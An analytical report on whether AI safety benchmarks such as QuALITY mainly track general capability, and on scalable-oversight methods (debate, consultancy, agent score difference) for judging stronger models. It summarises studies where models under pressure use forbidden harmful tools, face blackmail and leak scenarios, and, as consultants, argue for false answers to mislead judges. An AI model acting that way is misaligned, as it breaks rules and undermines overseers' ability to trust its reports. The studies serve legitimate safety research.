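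Even tests of accuracy do not always correlate highly with general capability. In HaluEval, models judge whether a response contains invented information. Ren and colleagues found that, in chat models, the capabilities correlation was 89.2% for HaluEval's dialogue questions but only 18.4% for its question-answering questions.

### What the factor represents

Finding a common factor does not reveal its cause. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in language models' scores is largely a proxy for model size. Researchers who study human intelligence do not have this problem, because people have no equivalent of a model's parameter count.

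Size could raise many scores at once because language models learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, and larger models trained on more text do this better. The text includes political arguments, mathematical reasoning and factual writing, so better prediction can help with many kinds of task. On this account, a model improves at reading stories and at answering medical questions for the same reason, without either skill producing the other.

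Ren and colleagues' results fit this account. In chat models, QuALITY had a slightly higher correlation with training compute (91.6%) than with the capabilities score (88.8%). A partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship between QuALITY (Q) and capability (C) would remain among models with the same training compute (T):

r_QC·T = (r_QC − r_QT r_CT) / √((1 − r_QT²)(1 − r_CT²)).

How much of the relationship between reading scores and capability remains after controlling for compute depends heavily on how closely capability follows compute. If that correlation were 0.90, the partial correlation between reading scores and capability would be about 0.36. If it were 0.965, the figure Ren and colleagues report for base models, the partial correlation would be only 0.04. This calculation is not in the paper, and the compute figures cover only 21 of the 26 chat models. It shows only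 that compute could account for most of the relationship.

Scale probably does not explain all of the correlation between benchmarks. According to Zhu, when Kearns removed the effect of model size from a set of scores, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Developers rarely publish the size of recent models, so Zhu used release date instead, which also reflects improvements in data and training methods. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing its effect reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to about 60%, but models that did well on one benchmark still tended to do well on the others.

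### Do the benchmarks require the same skills?

Another possibility is that QuALITY and the capability benchmarks require some of the same skills. Comparing the tasks suggests several matches:

| What a QuALITY question may require | Benchmarks in the capabilities score with a similar demand |
|---|---|
| Working out what a passage implies | LogiQA, MedQA |
| Keeping track of who or what a sentence refers to | Winogrande, LAMBADA |
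| Judging why something happened or what is likely to follow | COPA, HellaSwag |
| Knowing words and facts that the text does not explain | MMLU, ARC Challenge |
| Finding the relevant part of a text of several thousand words | None |

These matches make some correlation unsurprising, but they do not explain the pattern well. LAMBADA, which uses passages from novels, is the capability benchmark closest to reading fiction, but in base models it had the lowest capabilities correlation of the 12. MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, had one of the highest in both groups. The capabilities score therefore does not mainly measure skill at reading stories.

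WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, provides a more direct comparison. Ren and colleagues reported negative correlations because they counted correct answers against a model's safety. With the sign reversed, accuracy on WMDP had a capabilities correlation of 88.6% in chat models and 90.6% in base models, both within 0.2 percentage points of QuALITY's. Recalling facts about dangerous chemicals has little in common with reading a story, so a test can correlate this closely with capability without requiring QuALITY's reading skills.

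Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. The researchers dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings and calculated Spearman correlations between the rest.

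Excluding summarisation, capability benchmarks labelled as measuring the same concept correlated no more strongly on average than those labelled as measuring different concepts. This was true both of models released before October 2024 and of later ones.

Desai and colleagues then checked the result using answers to individual questions. They modelled the probability that model m answers question i correctly as

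P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_m − b_i))),

where θ_m is the model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared two versions of this formula, one with a single ability per model and the other with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured how well each version distinguished right from wrong answers that they had set aside. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. The improvement was 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge was therefore no more useful than separating one reasoning test from another.

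The study provides much less evidence about reading. It did not include QuALITY, and only three of its benchmarks were labeled as comprehension. The researchers dropped one of them, BoolQ, because the best models' scores were too close together. That left NarrativeQA, which asks for written answers about stories, and RAFT, which asks models to classify texts. These two tasks are quite different, and they provide only one correlation within the concept. QuALITY might still share a specific skill with other long-reading tests, but this study could not have detected it.

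### Does the multiple-choice format matter?

Like QuALITY, eight of the 12 capability benchmarks are multiple-choice. A model that is good at spotting implausible options could do well on all of them. Models can guess many QuALITY answers without reading the story, so this skill clearly affects their scores on it.

Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with an effect of format:

| Benchmarks | Average capabilities correlation, chat models | Average capabilities correlation, base models |
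|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice capability benchmarks | 86.6% | 90.8% |
| Four that require models to produce an answer | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| QuALITY | 88.8% | 90.5% |

(The averages are this report's calculations.) In chat models, every multiple-choice benchmark had a higher correlation than any of the four others, and QuALITY was close to the multiple-choice average in both groups. But two of the four others, MATH and GSM8K, test mathematics, so the subject may explain part of the gap. Multiple-choice tests also have an advantage because they make up two-thirds of the capabilities score. GPQA, which has four options per question, had a lower correlation than all eight multiple-choice capability benchmarks in both groups, so the format alone does not guarantee a high correlation.

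Desai and colleagues tested how format affects the correlations between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. They used a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. They divided the benchmarks into three formats: multiple-choice, written answers that software matches to a key, and written answers that another language model grades. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept, and both were statistically significant. When the researchers distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

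The larger coefficient is weak evidence about QuALITY. In this part of the study, a language model graded all but one of the refusal tests and none of the other tests, so dividing the benchmarks by grading method was almost the same as separating refusal tests from ability tests. The result could largely reflect reasoning and comprehension scores rising together while refusal scores follow a different pattern, which is also what one would expect from a common factor.

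The coefficient of 0.275 is more relevant because it comes from an analysis that distinguishes multiple-choice tests from written answers. But when the researchers grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models, the two formats did not separate cleanly. The clearest example of a format effect is a multiple-choice version of a refusal test, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with written refusal tests. Its correlations with two reasoning tests were 0.50 and 0.51. For both pairs, however, assuming separate abilities improved predictions of individual answers more than usual, so similar rankings did not mean that the tests measured the same thing.

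### QuALITY rewards only correct answers

On some tests, greater capability can lower a model's score. For example, a more capable model may be better at working out what a user wants to hear, and so do worse on a test of whether it resists repeating the user's opinion. QuALITY has no such conflict, because the model only has to choose the right answer.

BBQ, a test of social bias, has two versions of each question. In the ambiguous version, the passage does not contain enough information to answer. In an example from Desai and colleagues, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct choice is that nobody can tell, but a biased model might choose John. In the other version, the passage contains the answer, so the task is ordinary reading comprehension.

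| BBQ version | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supplies the answer | 76.8% | 83.6% |
| The passage is ambiguous | −37.3% | 30.8% |

In chat models, the correlation with general capability is strongly positive on the version of the test where there is an answer to find and negative on the version where there is not. Both versions have the same format, cover the same social categories and were run on the same 26 models, so none of these can explain the difference.

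The data do not firmly establish that more capable chat models do worse when the passage is ambiguous. The standard formula for 26 models gives the negative correlation a 95% interval from about −0.66 to 0.02, and for base models the interval for the ambiguous version also includes zero (neither calculation is in the paper). But for chat models, the interval when the passage supplies the answer runs from 0.54 to 0.89, so the two versions clearly differ. This difference does not entirely isolate the effect of conflicting incentives, because recognising that a passage lacks an answer is also a different skill from finding one.

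Ren and colleagues' study of calibration avoids that complication by scoring the same answers in two ways. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a 70% probability. On MMLU, chat models' calibration scores had a correlation of only 20.1% with their accuracy, while their Brier scores, which measure both accuracy and calibration, had a correlation of 95.5%. Since the answers were the same, the difference came entirely from what the scores measured.

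Because QuALITY rewards only correct answers, the factor common to models' abilities can appear in the score with nothing to offset it. This helps explain why QuALITY behaves like a capability benchmark even though researchers use it to study safety. The scoring would not produce a correlation with general capability if models' abilities were unrelated.

### The range of models

The correlation would probably be lower among models of similar ability, and a standard formula estimates by how much. If r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the smaller group's standard deviation in capability divided by the full group's, the expected correlation in the smaller group is

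r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For QuALITY, halving the spread of capability would reduce the correlation from 0.888 to

(0.888 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.789 + 0.789 × 0.25) ≈ 0.69.

The scores that Ren and colleagues published for each chat model make it possible to apply the formula to actual groups:

| Models compared | Spread of capability relative to all 26 | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 chat models | 1 | 0.89 |
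| A group with half the spread | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The 13 most capable | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| The 8 most capable | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| A group with a quarter of the spread | 0.25 | 0.43 |

This report's calculations are only illustrations. The formula applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlations, while Ren and colleagues used rankings. It also assumes that QuALITY scores rise in a straight line with capability, with the same spread around that line at every level. That assumption fails when many models approach a perfect score.

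If the expected correlation among the eight most capable models is 0.54, the capabilities score would explain only about 29% of the variation in their QuALITY scores. The rest would come from ability specific to reading, training methods, chance and anything else that affects one test more than another.

A wide range of models can only magnify a relationship that already exists. If the correlation in the full group were zero, the formula would give zero for every smaller group. The range also doesn't explain why some tests in the study correlated with capability much more strongly than others, since nearly all of them were run on the same models.

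### Which study would separate the explanations?

The best-supported explanation is a common factor, with scale as one of its main causes. It accounts for the high correlations between tests on very different subjects, and analyses of newer models still find it. The BBQ and calibration results suggest that the factor shows up most clearly when a score rewards only correct answers. The evidence for an additional effect of reading skills or format is weaker, partly because Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability before comparing benchmarks. They suggest that future studies do so by subtracting the part of each score that the first principal component predicts.

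For QuALITY, researchers could test a few dozen recent models from many developers, including several groups with similar training compute. They would need to calculate general ability from a balanced mixture of multiple-choice and written tests. Otherwise, subtracting it could also remove the effect of format. They could then give each model several versions of QuALITY: the usual one, one that requires written answers, and one that removes the relevant passage and adds "the text does not say" as an option. The explanations predict different results:

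| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Common factor alone | After subtracting general ability, QuALITY has almost no correlation with other tests |
| Shared reading skills | A correlation remains with other long-reading tests, including those with written answers |
| Shared format | A correlation remains with multiple-choice tests on unrelated subjects, but not when QuALITY requires written answers |
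| Only correct answers count | The correlation with capability falls sharply when the right choice is to say that the text gives no answer |
| Range of models | The correlation with capability falls among similar models by roughly the amount the formula predicts |

The explanations are compatible, so more than one of these results could occur. Part of the study would require relatively little new testing, because Desai and colleagues have published the answers and scores from their 53 models. Another team could run QuALITY on some of the same models and compare its rankings with dozens of existing rankings.

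## Does the correlation count against oversight research that uses QuALITY?

A model's QuALITY score is poor evidence that the model is safe, because the score correlates so closely with general capability. The correlation is much weaker evidence against experiments that use QuALITY to compare oversight protocols, since those experiments measure how well a judge decides with a given set of models. Ren and colleagues conclude more broadly that many methods developed for scalable oversight are capability research under another name.

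### The argument in five steps

Their discussion of scalable oversight and their advice to safety researchers fit together as follows:

1. Models' scores on QuALITY and GPQA mostly reflect general capability.
2. Oversight researchers develop their methods on these datasets and count more correct answers as success.
3. Many of the methods are therefore general ways of making models more capable.
4. If a safety benchmark follows capability closely, larger models will probably overcome the problem it measures.
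5. Safety researchers should therefore leave such problems alone and work on those that scale does not solve.

The last two steps adapt the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods designed for a fixed amount of computing power tend to perform worse than methods that can use more.

Step 1 has good support in QuALITY's correlation of 88.8%, at least for open models released up to early 2024.

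Step 2 has much less support. Ren and colleagues point out that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to describe work on mathematics performance and process-based feedback, which rewards the individual steps of a model's reasoning. Such methods can make a model better at answering questions alone, so the charge is plausible for that work. But their discussion does not cover the results of any debate or consultancy experiment. They describe QuALITY and GPQA as tests of whether systems maintain their performance "when human supervision is limited or impractical". That describes the experiments better than it describes the benchmarks, which involve no supervision.

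### Comparisons that hold the models fixed

A protocol can make a judge more accurate without any change in the models' ability. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both the judge and the model arguing, the judge's accuracy was 22 points higher with debate than with consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo's reading ability was the same in both conditions, so its QuALITY score cannot explain the difference.

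Ren and colleagues accept similar reasoning in their study of calibration. The Brier score, for which lower is better, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a),

where c is the model's confidence in an answer and a is its accuracy on all the answers it gives with that confidence. The first part measures calibration. The second is small when the model is highly accurate.

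A model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.21. A model that is always 98% confident but is right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it has a better Brier score, about 0.10. The researchers therefore call the Brier score highly misleading for comparing models, but they allow that it may isolate calibration in comparisons of techniques on a single model. Accuracy on QuALITY can work the same way. It is a reasonable measure of which protocol helps a judge more, even though it is a bad measure of which model is safer.

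A fair comparison needs the same judge and similar instructions as well as the same model, so that the protocol is the main difference between conditions. Instructions matter because a prompt that makes a model reason before it answers may raise its solo accuracy, which is a gain in capability even though the model has not changed.

Ren and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that such norms do not last. Their example is corruption robustness, or how well an image-recognition model performs on blurred or otherwise damaged pictures. Early researchers proposed measures that adjusted for a model's general ability, but later work shifted towards measures that correlated more closely with capability. Ren and colleagues expect the same pressure on any popular safety benchmark where developers can raise scores by building a more capable model.

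Their second example is the social-bias test BBQ. Its creators meant the unambiguous questions only as a contrast, yet developers such as Google DeepMind have reported accuracy on them as a safety result. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is still often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, although it ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests.

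But researchers do sometimes follow such norms. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it is common to keep the model constant when studying how well systems recognise inputs unlike their training data. The answer is also a prediction about how people will use QuALITY later, so it does not show that existing comparisons are wrong. It is a good reason to distrust a developer that reports high judge accuracy with its newest model and compares that result with an older study's. Some existing oversight research may have a similar problem. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater, the judge became 4 points more accurate, but the model may have become a better reader as well as a more helpful debater. Their comparison between debate and consultancy is less open to that objection.

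### Can a test of ability be a fair testing ground?

A measure can depend heavily on one thing and still be useful for studying another. Blood pressure rises with age, but doctors can use it to test a drug if the treated and untreated groups are similar in age.

Oversight experiments need a task on which the score reflects ability. If QuALITY scores were unrelated to capability, researchers who pair a stronger model with a weaker judge would have no reason to expect the stronger model to be the better reader. Step 1 therefore helps to justify using QuALITY as a testing ground. The GPQA paper proposes the same use for its own questions, saying that their difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". That claim is about what researchers could do with the questions, not what a high score would mean.

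Ren and colleagues would answer that a stated purpose offers little protection, as BBQ shows. They also list an argument for step 3 that does not depend on the correlation. Once AI systems surpass the people who label their training data, developers will need better feedback to keep improving them. A protocol that supplies this feedback would remove an obstacle to greater capability, so scalable oversight could amount to "late-stage capabilities" work. Ren and colleagues call this and several other arguments dubious because they do not trust verbal reasoning about which research helps safety.

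Still, the argument has some force. On QuALITY, much of debate's benefit seems to come from finding the right passages, and a technique that finds good evidence is useful for many purposes besides oversight. But the argument's own standard is "differential" progress, meaning that a technique should improve safety more than it improves other qualities. A protocol that helps a judge reject well-presented wrong answers might meet that standard even if developers also used it to train better models. The correlation between solo scores and capability cannot settle whether it does.

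### When scores barely vary

A high correlation can also exaggerate the danger of safetywashing. Ren and colleagues include "slope" in a diagram of their method, meaning how steeply benchmark scores rise with capability, but do not define it in their description of the method. A reader of the team's blog post asked what it added. In an ordinary linear regression,

slope = r × (standard deviation of benchmark scores / standard deviation of capability scores),

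where r is the ordinary correlation. Once the correlation is known, the slope mainly adds information about how much the benchmark scores vary.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.9 with capability, but scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point on the first and 15 on the second. A model one standard deviation more capable than another would score, on average, 0.9 points higher on the first benchmark and 13.5 points higher on the second. A safety method that added 5 points would stand out on the first benchmark, but on the second, a developer could gain much more just by using a more capable model.

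The reader suggested reporting the correlation alongside the variation in scores, or reporting the slope alone, since nobody would advertise a tiny improvement as a breakthrough. One of the researchers largely agreed. They had focused on correlations to have one standard measure across benchmarks, and had not thought closely about whether slopes would be better. The researcher said that when scores vary little between models of very different capability, a method aimed at safety will usually produce a disproportionately large improvement, though not always. Scores can also vary little for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality; for example, a test might be too crude to detect real differences.

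This objection probably does not justify using QuALITY as a safety benchmark for the models in the study. General progress in AI has raised scores from 55.4% for the best model in 2021 to 91.2% for GPT-4o. Among models that all score near the top, a high rank correlation would matter less, because the differences would be too small to advertise. How fast judge accuracy rises with the debaters' capability is more relevant to oversight experiments, and the correlation study did not measure that.

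### Does better reading make a model's help more trustworthy?

A model may understand a story perfectly and still argue for the wrong answer. In a related failure, the model in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment became more convincing but hardly more accurate. A rising solo score would not reveal either problem.

Ren and colleagues can accept this. They say that more capable AI does not necessarily carry less overall risk, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may also be more useful to someone building a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the extreme example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful designs that GPT-2 cannot. Ren and colleagues respond that current oversight benchmarks do not separate trustworthiness from accuracy, so researchers should measure trustworthiness directly. They are right about solo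 scores. But an experiment that assigns a helper the wrong answer half the time at least tests what happens when its help is untrustworthy, though it cannot show how often a model would choose to mislead a judge.

They found some evidence that tests of what models know correlate with capability differently from tests of what models do. ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, had a capabilities correlation of 82.2% in chat models. MACHIAVELLI, which places models in text adventure games and records whether they seek power or cause harm, had a correlation of −49.9%. However, the researchers warn against assuming that a test of behaviour is independent of capability without measuring the correlation.

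They also concede that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. This is a practical concern. Desai and colleagues examined 39 safety benchmarks covering seven concepts and found that tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Some of the tests may be invalid, or researchers may be using one label for several different things. In either case, a low correlation with capability does not show what a test measures.

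### What newer safety benchmarks show

Wang and colleagues asked a related question in July 2026: can a developer choosing a model for an AI agent rely on a single safety score? They measured general knowledge by combining MMLU and GPQA scores, then calculated how closely it followed three kinds of behaviour. To check two of the results, they later added more models:

| Behaviour tested | Correlation with knowledge, 2024–25 models | With more models |
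|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More knowledgeable models were better at completing tasks but not consistently safer. On the 20 models that took both tests, knowledge's correlation with task success was about 1.0 higher than its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48). This difference is better supported than either of the safety correlations, which changed considerably when the researchers added models. They could not tell whether those changes were more than chance, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory. The developer also seems to matter, since models from different companies had different safety scores despite similar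 knowledge scores.

The study also shows that a correlation can depend on how researchers score the same answers. R-Judge, the test of judging agents' actions, has models act much like the judge in an oversight experiment. Its usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe records that models recognised correlated with it at 0.16.

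F1 also rewards a judge that exercises no judgement. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Consultancy experiments on QuALITY avoid a similar weakness by assigning the consultant the correct answer only half the time.

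A test of behaviour can also measure capability by accident. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to cause harm but fails looks safer than one that succeeds, even if both were equally willing. Making the agent more capable could lower its safety score without changing its intentions.

In August 2026, a larger study looked for abilities common to eight safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark by modelling its chance of giving the response that the benchmark rewards as

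P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ_m − b_i))).

This is the formula for ability and difficulty that Desai and colleagues used, plus a term, a_i, that lets some questions separate models more sharply than others.

A factor analysis of the 134 models with complete data favoured three factors, which together explained 77% of the variation in these abilities. One factor alone explained 47% and fitted the data poorly. The researchers interpret the three as:

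- refusal strictness, or how readily a model declines requests
- truthfulness
- contextual harm, based on one test of harmful requests and one of health questions

Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01. Within the strictness factor, models that scored well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look suspicious, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

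The three-factor result is tentative. Two of the factors rest on only two benchmarks each, and the researchers say they cannot clearly choose between two and three factors. They also did not compare the factors with general capability. The truthfulness factor may well track it, since TruthfulQA, one of that factor's two benchmarks, had a capabilities correlation of 81.2% in Ren and colleagues' chat models. The study is good evidence that no single number captures all eight benchmarks, but it does not show which factors improve with scale.

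In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what models would do from what they can do. Each scenario gives a model two tools for completing a task, one safe and one that the instructions forbid because it is harmful. Both are easy to use, so skill should matter little. The safe tool always returns an error, and up to 12 messages put the model under increasing pressure, for instance from a deadline or a lack of resources. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool.

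Across 12 models, the average rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it. Under pressure, individual models ranged from 10.5% (OpenAI's o3) to 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). When asked, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the harmful tool was not allowed. Nearly all of them would therefore have got full marks on a test of whether they knew the rule, and their scores would not have shown these differences.

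Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings, which come from people comparing the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They conclude that general capability is largely separate from safe behaviour, but the evidence for that is thin. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.64 (this calculation is not in the paper), so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction. Higher-rated models were slightly safer according to its text, but used forbidden tools slightly more according to a figure caption. Chat ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability. An earlier version of these ratings had a capabilities correlation of 62.1% in Ren and colleagues' analysis, well below QuALITY's. The paper has stronger evidence for its other finding,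 a gap between what models said and what they did.

Taken with the earlier results, these studies suggest that scores on tests of accuracy usually rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour may rise, fall or show no trend. QuALITY is a test of accuracy. Judge accuracy is harder to classify because it depends both on how well the models read and argue and on whether the protocol exposes misleading arguments.

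### Will scale solve the oversight problem?

Ren and colleagues apply step 4 only to a benchmark that "meaningfully captures a desired safety property", and they argue that QuALITY does not isolate one. If they are right, its correlation with capability suggests that reading scores will rise as models improve, but gives no reason to expect better oversight. The correlation would suggest that supervision gets easier only if reading scores measured how well people could supervise a model. In a footnote to their blog post, the team acknowledges that a highly correlated benchmark may fail to capture the safety property that matters.

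The debate experiments are more informative about scale. As Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The improvements were modest and the models are now old, but the results suggest that more capable models can help or harm a judge's accuracy depending on the protocol.

This matters because Ren and colleagues also recommend judging new safety techniques by how much they make safety improve with scale. By that standard, a high correlation between the debaters' capability and judge accuracy would be a success for debate, because developers who used the protocol could expect oversight to improve as their models did. A critic who saw only the correlation might mistake this for safetywashing.

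Step 5 is sensible advice about where to direct research, but it does not justify abandoning scalable oversight. That would require evidence that judges make better decisions with more capable helpers even without a protocol to keep the helpers honest, and the consultancy results suggest that they do not.

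## Which score separates the oversight method from the model's ability?

No score in current use completely separates the oversight method from the model's ability. The agent score difference, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, removes the effect of how honest today's models are. But it still rises with the judge's ability, and it can change with the helper's ability too. To tell a better method from a better model, a reader needs results from experiments that change one and keep the other the same.

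### Accuracy, gain and share of the gap

Judge accuracy can rise simply because the helper has improved, and protocol gain still credits the protocol with everything the helper brings, including any hidden text. A third measure is the share of the gap recovered, which Khan and colleagues used for debate. With the strong model's solo accuracy as the ceiling, a judge who scores 55 alone and 75 with help from a model that scores 90 recovers 20/35, or 0.57, of the gap. The table compares that case with three invented variations:

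| Situation | Judge alone | Model alone | Judge with help | Protocol gain | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 55 | 90 | 75 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Better model, same protocol | 55 | 96 | 79 | 24 | 0.59 |
| Judge reads excerpts, with no arguments | 55 | 90 | 72 | 17 | 0.49 |
| Judge always believes the original model | 55 | 90 | 90 | 35 | 1.00 |

The share of the gap barely changes when the model improves, which is its main advantage. But a judge who exercises no oversight gets the best result on all three measures.

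In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) defined the ratio for a training experiment without debates or judges. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The ceiling was the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. A ratio of 0 meant that the large model did no better than its small supervisor, and a ratio of 1 meant that it reached the ceiling.

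Their results show that dividing by the gap does not remove the effect of model size. On 22 language tasks, larger models recovered a larger share of the gap, often more than half, but on chess puzzles they recovered a smaller share from the same supervisor. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the share was usually around 10%. These differences arose with the same training method, so a study that reports 50% where another reports 30% may have used a better method, a different size of model or an easier task.

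The ratio was more informative when the models stayed the same and only the training method changed. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that reinforced the student's own confident predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median ratio on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. If the judge scores 85 alone and the model scores 90, one extra correct answer out of 100 changes the ratio by 0.2. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the ratio is invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling.

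The share of the gap closed can also exceed 1. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment on QuALITY, people scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with an assistant that scored 59.2% when asked directly. The assistant raised their score by 28.2 points, and the gap between their score alone and the assistant's was 10.6 points, so the share is about 2.7 (this calculation is not in the paper). The participants could score higher than the assistant because they could read parts of the story themselves. For this kind of task, a better ceiling is the score of a judge who has the whole text, which Khan and colleagues used.

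### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call blind trust in the agent (their word for the stronger model) "OpenTrust". On a sample of mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score higher on judge accuracy than any real protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong agent.

Their alternative is to measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. For each question, the experimenter runs the protocol twice. In the first run the agent argues for the true answer, and p_T is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the second run it argues for the false answer, and p_F is the probability the judge gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

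ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

A positive value means that the agent is more likely to be believed when it tells the truth than when it lies. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0, which means the protocol gives the agent no reason to tell the truth.

Consider two protocols with the following invented results, using natural logarithms:

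| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability for an argued truth | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Judge's probability for an argued falsehood | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Agent score difference | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Average probability on the correct answer if the agent argues for it 90% of the time | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| The same if the agent argues for it half the time | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| The same if the agent never argues for it | 0.40 | 0.75 |

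The judge is more confident in true arguments under Protocol A, but also finds false ones convincing. A looks better when the agent is mostly honest, but loses its advantage once the agent argues for the truth less than 70% of the time. If the agent always lied, the judge would do worse than chance. B has the better ASD however often the agent argues for the truth, because the ASD depends only on what the agent would earn from each choice.

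Protocol B also looks like a debate. When two copies of a model write their arguments at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever copy counts as "the agent", so p_F is 1 − p_T. The ASD is then log(p_T / (1 − p_T)), which is just the judge's belief in the right answer expressed as log-odds. Under consultancy, the two runs produce different transcripts, so the ASD contains information that a single run cannot supply.

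*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al.) had already used a similar quantity for debate alone, subtracting each debater's Elo rating for defending wrong answers from its rating for defending correct ones. Between equal opponents, a 200-point difference implies that the judge chooses correctly about 76% of the time. The ASD extends the idea to protocols without an opponent.

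### Testing the measure

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution to each. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and the agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Both Claude models argued with and without a calculator, which the judge never had. The calculator gave them an advantage in tools as well as in general ability, whereas QuALITY experiments usually create the advantage by hiding the text from the judge.

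The study compared debate and consultancy, each in four versions, with two simpler arrangements. In the first, the judge had no help. The study treats this as a model of supervised learning, because the agent scores well by agreeing with what the judge already believes. In the second, called "Propaganda" and used as a model of RLHF, the judge read a single argument and could not reply.

Their results use a form of the ASD based on squared errors, because a logarithm becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability. Their printed formula simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), which ranges from −2 to 2. The second column of figures below shows the judge's expected score, where 0 is perfect. This score accounts for agents being more likely to argue for the answer that earns them a higher reward.

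| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| Single argument | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |

Debate scored highest on both measures, but its lead over no help was small. The unaided judge's ASD of 1.235 means it gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81%, and the two simultaneous versions of debate raised this to about 85% or 86% (these conversions are not in the paper). The judge could already do much of the mathematics. Neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters wrote in sequence or simultaneously made a significant difference. The researchers suspect the problems were too simple for longer debates to help.

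The poor result for consultancy is more surprising. Reading one argument left the ASD almost unchanged, while talking to a consultant reduced it by about 70% or more. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which told consultants that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The agents in the other protocols had a differently worded prompt. An experiment with matching prompts would show how much of the drop comes from the conversation.

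The researchers describe the experiment as a small demonstration and call for tests with more questions, judges and agents. The experiment supports the claim that the measure works in practice more strongly than the claim that debate is the best protocol.

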